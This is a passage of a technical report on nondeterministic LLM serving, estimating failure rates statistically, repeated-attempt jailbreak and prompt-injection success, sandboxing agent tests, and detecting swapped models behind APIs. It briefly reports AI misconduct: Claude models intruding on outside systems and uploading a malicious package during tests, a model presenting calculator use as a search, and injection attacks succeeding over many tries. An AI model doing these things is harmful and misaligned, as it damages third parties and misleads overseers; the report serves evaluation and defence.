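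Reasoning models' outputs vary most because these models generate so much text before answering. On AIME'24, the length of the Qwen model's replies to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. The model's token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones.

Individual answers can also change while average accuracy stays almost the same. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load. Each model's accuracy moved by only 0.3 points, but the text from Qwen3-30B-A3B changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16.

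Computing in FP32 removes most of the variation but roughly doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32 by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged, compared with over 90% in BF16 on MATH500.

### Kernels that ignore the batch

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same output whatever else is in the batch. The simplest way to achieve this is to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, even when another order would be faster.

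Attention is harder to make repeatable because it adds up contributions from all the earlier text, and a long text is slow to process unless several cores share it. An ordinary kernel splits the text into a number of pieces that depends on the load. It might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 one time and five of 200 the next. Thinking Machines Lab kept the size of the pieces constant. With a size of 256, 1,000 tokens always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the subtotals never change. With its batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical.

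The open-source serving software SGLang soon adopted the idea in a deterministic mode, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). In one set of 50 trials, the ordinary server produced 18 different outputs and the new mode produced one. The mode also works above temperature 0, because the server calculates the random part of each draw from a seed that the customer supplies. However, Xin and colleagues found that these seeded replies still changed in all 20 tests in which a neighbouring request used a different sampling method.

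vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar mode, still in beta, for recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel accelerators. An earlier release of vLLM needed an H100 or newer. The developers have checked the mode on models that include DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. DeepSeek has built its own batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports "minimal performance overhead" without giving an overall figure.

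Batch invariance doesn't make different types of GPU produce the same results, because their circuits group additions differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that does, using only standard multiply-and-add operations that every GPU rounds the same way.

### The cost in speed, and how it fell in 2026

Gond and colleagues showed how much the first deterministic modes could slow a shared server. The server produced 931 tokens per second for a batch of eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven answers had to be repeatable, the whole batch had to use the slower deterministic kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second.

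An alternative, LLM-42, generates text with the ordinary kernels and then recomputes it in fixed-size blocks. If a token differs, the server goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no correction, and the server skips the check for customers who don't need repeatable answers.

Other designs keep the fast kernels and control what goes into them. Many kernels always add in the same order when the batch has the same shape, so *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a repeatable shape, and *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape. Detent works on the previous step, when the server chooses a kernel based on the batch. It finds the few values through which the batch affects that choice and fixes them in advance to suit the expected traffic.

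| Measured by | Method | Cost compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | First batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests |
| LMSYS, 2025 | SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% slower on average |
| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.6 to 6.3 times the delay per token |
| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 2.8 to 10.3 times the delay per token |
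| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | Detent | 1.01 to 1.22 times the delay per token |
| *BlockLock*, 2026 | Fixed shape, batches of four | 5% to 7% slower |

The highest figures for the older modes come from overloaded servers, where requests queued for longer and longer. Detent's low figures depend on traffic that matches its tuning. In the worst mismatch Xin and colleagues measured, a token took 4.17 times as long as with the right settings. Even so, a provider that can predict its traffic no longer has to halve its speed to get repeatable answers.

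Cankaya's approach is to leave the kernels unchanged and keep better records. Ordinary servers reproduced their results exactly when the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of the model between GPUs and batch size were all the same. Only the batch size changes during normal service, so it is the only extra number the provider needs to log for each forward pass. The provider should probably log prefix-cache hits too, since Xin and colleagues found that these can also change how additions are grouped.

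### What an API customer can control

A customer with only API access can do little about this variation. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says that setting a seed gives "(mostly) deterministic" outputs, and that a fingerprint returned with each reply shows when the company has changed its systems. In 2023, OpenAI expected such changes a few times a year. Microsoft warns that replies can differ even when the seed and fingerprint match.

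Some of these controls are also disappearing. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, so setting it to 0 has no effect. A customer who needs the same output every time has to get that from the provider or run an open model.

### What repeatability gives a tester

**Replaying an incident.** Suppose the booking assistant cancels the wrong flight. If the company has saved the full prompt, the settings and seed, and every reply from the airline's system, it can rerun the request on the same setup and reproduce the error. It can then remove one piece of the prompt at a time to find what triggered it. The replay must use the saved replies instead of live calls, or the assistant may cancel another flight.

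**Isolating a change.** If a developer edits the system prompt and 20 of 1,319 answers change, those changes can't be attributed to the edit on an ordinary server, since load alone changed 33 answers in the Qwen test. On a repeatable server, all 20 result from the edit. The edit may only have reversed some near-ties, so the developer still has to check whether the new answers are better or worse.

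**Auditing.** An auditor with the weights and the same setup can rerun a sample of logged requests and require an exact match, so a dishonest provider can't blame rounding for differences caused by a modified model or by data hidden in replies. The auditor may not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote software that reproduces the arithmetic of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor, and checked it on a full pass through a small Qwen model. Customers don't have a closed model's weights, so they need other ways to compare it with a reference.

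A repeatable answer can still be wrong. In the maths test, Qwen3-30B-A3B produced the same text at every load when run in SGLang's deterministic mode, and it got the same 84 problems wrong each time.

Repeatability can hide a fault. A deterministic server would have returned only one of the 80 Feynman texts, however often the tester asked, so the tester would have missed an error in any of the other 79. If the provider tests in deterministic mode but serves customers with the ordinary kernels, some customers may receive those other texts.

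The guarantee also covers only one exact input. "Can I move my flight to Friday?" and "Could I move my flight to Friday?" are different sequences of tokens, so the model may answer them differently, even though it repeats the same answer to each. Yuan and colleagues list prompt formatting among the factors that affect results. A tester should therefore use exact replay to investigate a known failure, and vary the seed and the wording to estimate how often failures occur.

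## Testing for failures when outputs vary

When a service's answers vary, the result of a single test depends partly on chance, so a tester learns more by estimating the failure rate. The tester first defines a failure and chooses prompts, then samples answers at production settings, grades them, calculates an interval for the rate, and decides whether the rate is acceptable.

### Defining a failure and choosing prompts

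The definition of failure should settle borderline cases before anyone sees the results. For the travel company's booking assistant, a failure might be any change to a booking that the customer did not request. The company must also decide whether refusing a legitimate change counts as a failure. These choices can change the result substantially. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested whether four open models refused harmful requests. With three possible verdicts (refusal, partial compliance and full compliance), the verdict changed between runs for 24.9% of requests. Counting partial compliance as refusal reduced this to 11.4%.

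A failure rate is an average over the prompts in the test, so it applies only to requests like those. The best source of realistic prompts is recent traffic from customers who allow this use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes real conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and counts the failures. After release, the company measures the same failures in live traffic to check its forecast. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

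Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Overall, their method did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the test environment differed from the live service.

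Artificial prompts are useful for comparing models but can't replace real traffic. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies, using as few as 200 test prompts generated from a mathematically defined distribution. The estimates vary substantially with the distribution, and the paper warns against reading them as rates in deployment.

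### Sampling at production settings

The test should use the live service's system prompt, temperature, number format and serving software, since each can change the answers. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to each model with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing only the seed changed the verdict on 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1. Across all 20 runs, the verdict changed for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. These models had 7 to 12 billion weights, and larger ones may vary less.

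Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt. For Llama, one sample matched the majority verdict of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 95.1% of the time. Three samples are enough to learn what a model usually does, but a majority vote hides occasional failures. If a model complies with a harmful request in 3 of 20 runs, the majority verdict is a refusal even though the failure rate is 15%. At that rate, three samples would all miss the failure 61% of the time (0.85³). To estimate a failure rate, the tester should count every failed answer.

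### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Few teams can read thousands of answers, so they usually have another language model grade them. The grader's mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Let θ be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the grader catches, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The share of all answers that it flags is

m = sθ + f(1 − θ)

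which gives

θ = (m − f) / (s − f)

This correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model graders. Suppose the true failure rate is 2%, and the grader catches 90% of failures but also flags 2% of good answers. It flags 3.76% of all answers, and more than half of those flags are wrong. The formula gives (0.0376 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 2%, the true failure rate.

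The tester has to estimate s and f from graded answers that people have also labelled. If the grader wrongly flags 10 of 500 good answers, f is about 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 3.6%. Putting the ends of that interval into the formula gives true failure rates of 3.0% and 0.2%. Labelling more good answers by hand would narrow this range of failure rates, but grading another 100,000 answers by machine wouldn't narrow it much.

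Graders also sometimes label the same text differently, both from one grader to another and when one grader labels it repeatedly. When two of Larsen's graders labelled the same 35,005 answers, Llama 3.1 70B marked 5.6% as full compliance and Claude 3.5 Haiku marked 8.3%. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave identical answers with all five seeds for 154 requests, but Claude's labels for those identical answers varied on nine of the requests.

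A correction measured on one system may be wrong for the next. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a grader's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, and recommends checking a random sample by hand. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), diagnostics can reveal that a comparison is unreliable but can't fully make up for a poor grader. A fixed answer key also needs checking. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark, and found that 16 reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

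### How many trials a claim needs

A test without failures still leaves room for a substantial failure rate. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n independent trials without a failure, to 5% gives the highest rate p that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials this is about 1%. A service with that failure rate would produce 100,000 failures in 10 million requests. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many trials:

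| Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed without a failure | Failures still possible in 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 2.3%.

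When the test finds failures, the tester should report a confidence interval as well as the rate. Six failures in 300 trials give a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 4.3% by the Wilson method, which works well for small rates.

The provider should set the highest acceptable failure rate before testing and release the model only if the upper bound is below it. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, it can run 299 trials and allow no failures, 473 and allow one, or 628 and allow two. It must commit to one plan before testing. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test, but if the team can run the test up to ten times and accept any pass, that chance rises to 40%. A team that wants to check results as they arrive can use a confidence sequence, an interval designed to remain valid however often the team checks it.

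Comparing two versions takes far more trials than most teams expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 2% to 3%, this is 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 trials per version. With only 300 trials each, the test would detect the rise about 12% of the time. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 trials per version.

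### Repeated answers to the same prompt

These formulas assume independent trials, but ten answers to one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The correlation within a prompt, ρ, measures how strongly. It is 0 if every prompt has the same failure rate, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. With k answers to each of m prompts, the equivalent number of independent trials is

n = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

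If ρ is 0.5, ten answers to each of 300 prompts give as much information as 3,000 / 5.5, or about 545, independent trials. At a failure rate of 2%, the margin of error is then about 1.2 percentage points, not the 0.5 calculated by treating all 3,000 answers as independent. Taking 1,000 answers per prompt would raise the number of equivalent independent trials only to 599, while asking 3,000 different prompts once each would raise it to 3,000.

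To estimate an average failure rate, a tester should therefore spend most of the budget on new prompts. Repeated answers to the same prompt help to find prompts that fail only occasionally. To calculate the interval from such data, the tester can draw prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the answers to each prompt together, and recalculate the rate. After repeating this thousands of times, the tester takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval.

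### Being right every time

Average accuracy can also hide how often a model succeeds on every attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of one original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times.

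The strictest score is the probability that all 16 answers are correct when a model answers each of a family's four prompts four times. If a model answers one prompt correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, are all correct is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that is right five times out of six has an accuracy of 83% on that prompt, but the chance that all four picked answers are correct is only 5/15, or 33%.

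The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Small differences in accuracy became large under this stricter score. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on the strict score. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and half from prompts it failed only sometimes.

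GPT-6.2 Astra had an accuracy of 97.8% and a strict score, which requires all 16 answers to a prompt to be correct, of 92.4%. The strict score would have been about 70% if the answers were independent, but the failures fell on a small number of prompts. Failing one prompt only weakly predicted failure on its close variants, with a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20 among the top 12 models. Testing a few rewordings can therefore reveal failures that repeating the original prompt would miss.

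Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed in preliminary tests, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary use. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so a text-only service might do much better. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, but nobody tested them on 16 answers per family, so the results don't show that people are more consistent than the models. The grading seems fairly reliable for answers marked wrong, since an audit found that only 3% of them might have been acceptable. The audit did not cover answers marked right.

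### Attackers who can try again

An ordinary user gets one answer and has a problem only if it fails, but an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five open models, without any tricks to get around their refusals:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples at temperature 1 |
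|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Grading errors may explain part of the increase. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 safe answers.

An attacker can also reword the request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to deceive. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%.

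In practice, success grows more slowly than the repeated-trial formula predicts from the average rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security company Gray Swan for an older Claude model:

| Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Prediction if every attempt had a 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

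The likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others and are broken within a few attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. Under this model, after many attempts, each tenfold increase multiplies the share of targets still unbroken by about the same factor. In the table, that share falls from 66.4% to 37%, a factor of 0.56. If the pattern continued, 1,000 attempts would leave about 21% unbroken, a success rate of about 79%.

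Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first try but more successful by the fifteenth. A security test should therefore report success rates for several different numbers of attempts, including as many as a determined attacker could make.

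It should also report results separately for each way of using the model. According to VentureBeat, a prompt-injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In another Gray Swan test, attacks allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against the newer Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

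### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Direct sampling becomes impractical for very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its replay method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A provider that has the weights can measure rarer failures with importance sampling. It draws answers from a version of the model altered to fail more often, then corrects for the alteration. If the original model produces answer x with probability p(x) and the altered one produces it with probability q(x), each harmful answer counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure.

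For example, suppose the original model gives harmful answers with probability 0.0001 and the altered model with probability 0.2. In 500 samples, the altered model produces about 100 harmful answers. If each has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. Sampling the original model 500 times would produce no harmful answers 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The altered model must fail in the same ways as the original, because the method can easily miss a kind of failure that the altered model seldom produces.

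Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test. They estimate each prompt's probability p of producing the unwanted output and look at the highest values. In many cases, −log p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The first two rows below are invented measurements, and the other two follow from the rule:

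| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ p for the riskiest prompt | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.25 × 0.75 ≈ 1.69 | 2.1% |

The method fits a line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were this close and about a third were too low. The forecasts can warn a developer that a problem is likely to appear at scale, but they are too rough to show that a failure rate is below a strict limit.

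The extrapolation fits a line to only ten prompts, so a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, but a model can give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than about three orders of magnitude beyond the test, drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and assumed that attackers do not adapt. If customers start using the model for something new, or a failure depends on a trigger that no test prompt contains, a line fitted to the old prompts will not predict the resulting failures.

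### Putting firm limits outside the model

Attackers adapt their prompts, so a success rate measured on last year's attacks describes only those attacks. Even a thousand failed attacks don't put an upper limit on how often an untried method would succeed. Statistical tests can't guarantee that a model will never take a dangerous action, so a provider that needs this guarantee has to block the action in ordinary code.

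The booking assistant, for instance, could propose a cancellation but leave a separate program to carry it out. That program would check that the booking belongs to the logged-in customer and ask the customer to confirm on a screen that the model can't control. If the program is correct, no output from the model can cancel another customer's flight. Developers can test the program in the conventional way.

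Information-flow control extends this idea to prompt injection. The code labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything the model derives from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. A rule can then block a payment or an outgoing email whenever its contents depend on untrusted text. Microsoft's FIDES uses this method to deterministically block prompt injection hidden in outside material, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

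Strict rules also block some legitimate work, such as paying an invoice that arrived by email, unless a person approves the exception. The rules can't detect whether the assistant has explained the fare conditions correctly. The provider still needs to measure failure rates for everything the rules allow.

### Isolating tests of agents

Testing an agent can cause harm if its tools reach real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported further unintended actions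 on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Measuring rare failures takes many runs, and each run gives the agent another chance to do harm outside the test.

One solution is to simulate the tools. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions with a new model, it used a second language model to produce the tools' responses. The second model could consult a copy of the code from the time of the session, records of earlier tool responses, and some live sources that it could read but not change. A third model, given the task of telling simulated sessions from real ones, mistook simulated sessions for real ones 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model didn't have these resources, the rate was only 11.6%.

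A team testing agents should block outside connections at the network level, since telling the model that it is in a simulation does not stop it from reaching a real server. The test environment should contain only invented customer data and credentials that work nowhere else. Before each series of runs, a script should try to connect to an outside address from inside the environment, and the tests should start only if the connection fails. Monitoring software outside the agent's control should log every connection attempt and stop the run if one succeeds.

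## Checking that the served model is still the one that was tested

A failure rate applies only to the system the tester measured, and the system behind an API can change while the model's name stays the same. The provider may update the weights, compress them to save memory, edit the system prompt, or send some requests to servers with different settings. Engineers may introduce a bug in the serving software, or a flipped bit may corrupt a weight in memory. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of the Grok chatbot on X three times, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) recount in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

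### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025:

| Bug | What went wrong | Models | Introduced | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September |
| Output corruption | A wrong setting made very unlikely tokens probable, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
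| Faulty token selection | A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most likely token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change in load balancing on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because the router tended to send follow-up messages to the same server as the first.

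The events behind the token-selection bug began in December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. They added a workaround. The following August they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug, in which a fast, approximate search for the most likely tokens returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

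Anthropic's evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each bug also had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Noise in test results can hide an error that affects few requests. Suppose a model fails 10% of test tasks normally and 40% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall failure rate rises to 10.24%. By the sample-size formula for comparing two versions, detecting that rise would take about 250,000 tests before the change and as many after it. If 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, the failure rate rises to 14.8%, and about 740 tests before and after are enough. Even then, the test requests must take the same route as customers' requests, because tests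 sent directly to a correctly configured server would miss the error.

Anthropic switched to an exact search for the top tokens and accepted a small loss of speed. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, added a deployment test for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

### Similar cases since then

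In April 2026 Anthropic traced new complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The API was unaffected, so monitoring it would not have revealed any of them:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug deleted it again at every later turn until 10 April.
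- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. It removed the instruction four days later, after a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop.

Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with the short-answer instruction. Code reviews and automated tests had missed the reasoning bug, which an unrelated display change hid in most sessions. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and wants more staff to use the same version as customers.

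OpenAI's engineers investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes how they narrowed down the possible causes by removing more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn on parts of the software for some users. A better feedback tool let them trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had processed it. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened another investigation with a status notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which covered three parts of its API. The first update gave no cause.

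### Comparing two samples of answers

A customer can't inspect the servers but can compare the API's answers with a reference. The reference can come from the published weights if the model is open, but for a closed model it has to come from the same API's earlier answers. In that case, the comparison can reveal a change but not whether the original was correct.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared answers using the maximum mean discrepancy, which the copying detector described earlier applies to queries. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same character or token.

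To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the difference. The tester repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test caught a median of 77.4% of changes such as compression and watermarking. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. One Perplexity endpoint was about as far from the original Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI passed every test. One of the researchers co-founded the company, but no provider saw the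 results before publication.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial resellers and flagged models that one of them sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini. The paper cautions that a pass on the sampled prompts does not prove that the reseller is serving the right model.

### Checks cheap enough to run every hour

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reduced the cost by sending the letter "x" and requesting one token with its log-probabilities. The log-probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compare averages over several requests. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

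Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the text. They look for prompts on which two first tokens are almost tied. At a temperature of 0.001, two tokens with equal logits each appear half the time. If an update raises one logit by 0.01, that token's probability becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−0.01 / 0.001)) ≈ 99.995%

At temperature 1 the same update would move it only from 50% to 50.25%. To find such prompts, the researchers send many very short ones three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that get different answers. Batch-invariant serving could remove this variation, but a customer could then check that the outputs match exactly.

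The table gives the cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The last column is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a changed model looks more suspicious than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Cost per year | AUC on small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test of 50-token answers | $146 | 0.67 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |
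| Log-probabilities of one token | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Five near-tied prompts, three answers each | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The last figure comes from a later version of the benchmark with more models, so the small gap between the two cheapest methods means little.

Both teams also monitored commercial services. One team tracked log-probabilities on 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The other team used near-tied prompts on 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

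These methods detect that something changed, but not whether it matters. A new GPU driver can trigger the same alarm as a new model.

### Setting the false-alarm rate

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily on an unchanged model, will raise about 18 false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the tester can divide 5% by the number of checks:

0.05 / 365 ≈ 0.00014

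The smallest p-value that a shuffling test can reliably measure is about one divided by the number of shuffles, so this threshold takes at least 7,300 shuffles. Hourly checks would need about 175,000. With a stricter threshold, the test also misses more real changes unless the samples are larger.

Reusing a small reference sample can also produce runs of false alarms. If the sample happens to be unusual, every later check compares the model with the same unusual answers. The reference sample should therefore be much larger than the daily sample.

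Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used a stricter rule for their hourly data. They reported a change only if the difference exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. This avoids alarms on noisy endpoints, but the researchers had no record of the real changes, so they could not measure how many they missed.

### Finding a substitute behind some of the requests

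A dishonest provider or reseller might use a cheaper model for only some requests. Honest providers also differ from one another in temperature, default system prompts and penalties for repetition, so a simple comparison may flag them too. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, separate the two cases by scoring every answer with the claimed model's weights:

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Here s_t is the surprise at token t, the negative logarithm of its probability under the claimed model. H_t is the expected surprise at that position, and σ_t² is its variance. If an answer's total surprise is 70, and the expected total is 50 with a standard deviation of 5, its score is 4. An unusual setting shifts the scores of all answers together, so the method first finds the temperature that centres them. It then counts the answers that still score above 3.

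On 26 honest endpoints, the method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% per audit. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for under $0.16 in API charges. The older two-sample test, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, detected none of the substitutions used to compare the two methods.

The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. In one setting, the method detected it no more than 7% of the time, even when the older release answered a quarter of the requests. Heavily compressed models also passed when their answers were short. A customer who has to rule out compression needs a more sensitive test.

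### Recomputing the answers

Anyone with the weights can check the answers more precisely. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, build on the way many servers draw a token. The server adds a random number g_i, determined by the seed, to each logit z_i and chooses the token with the largest

z_i + T × g_i

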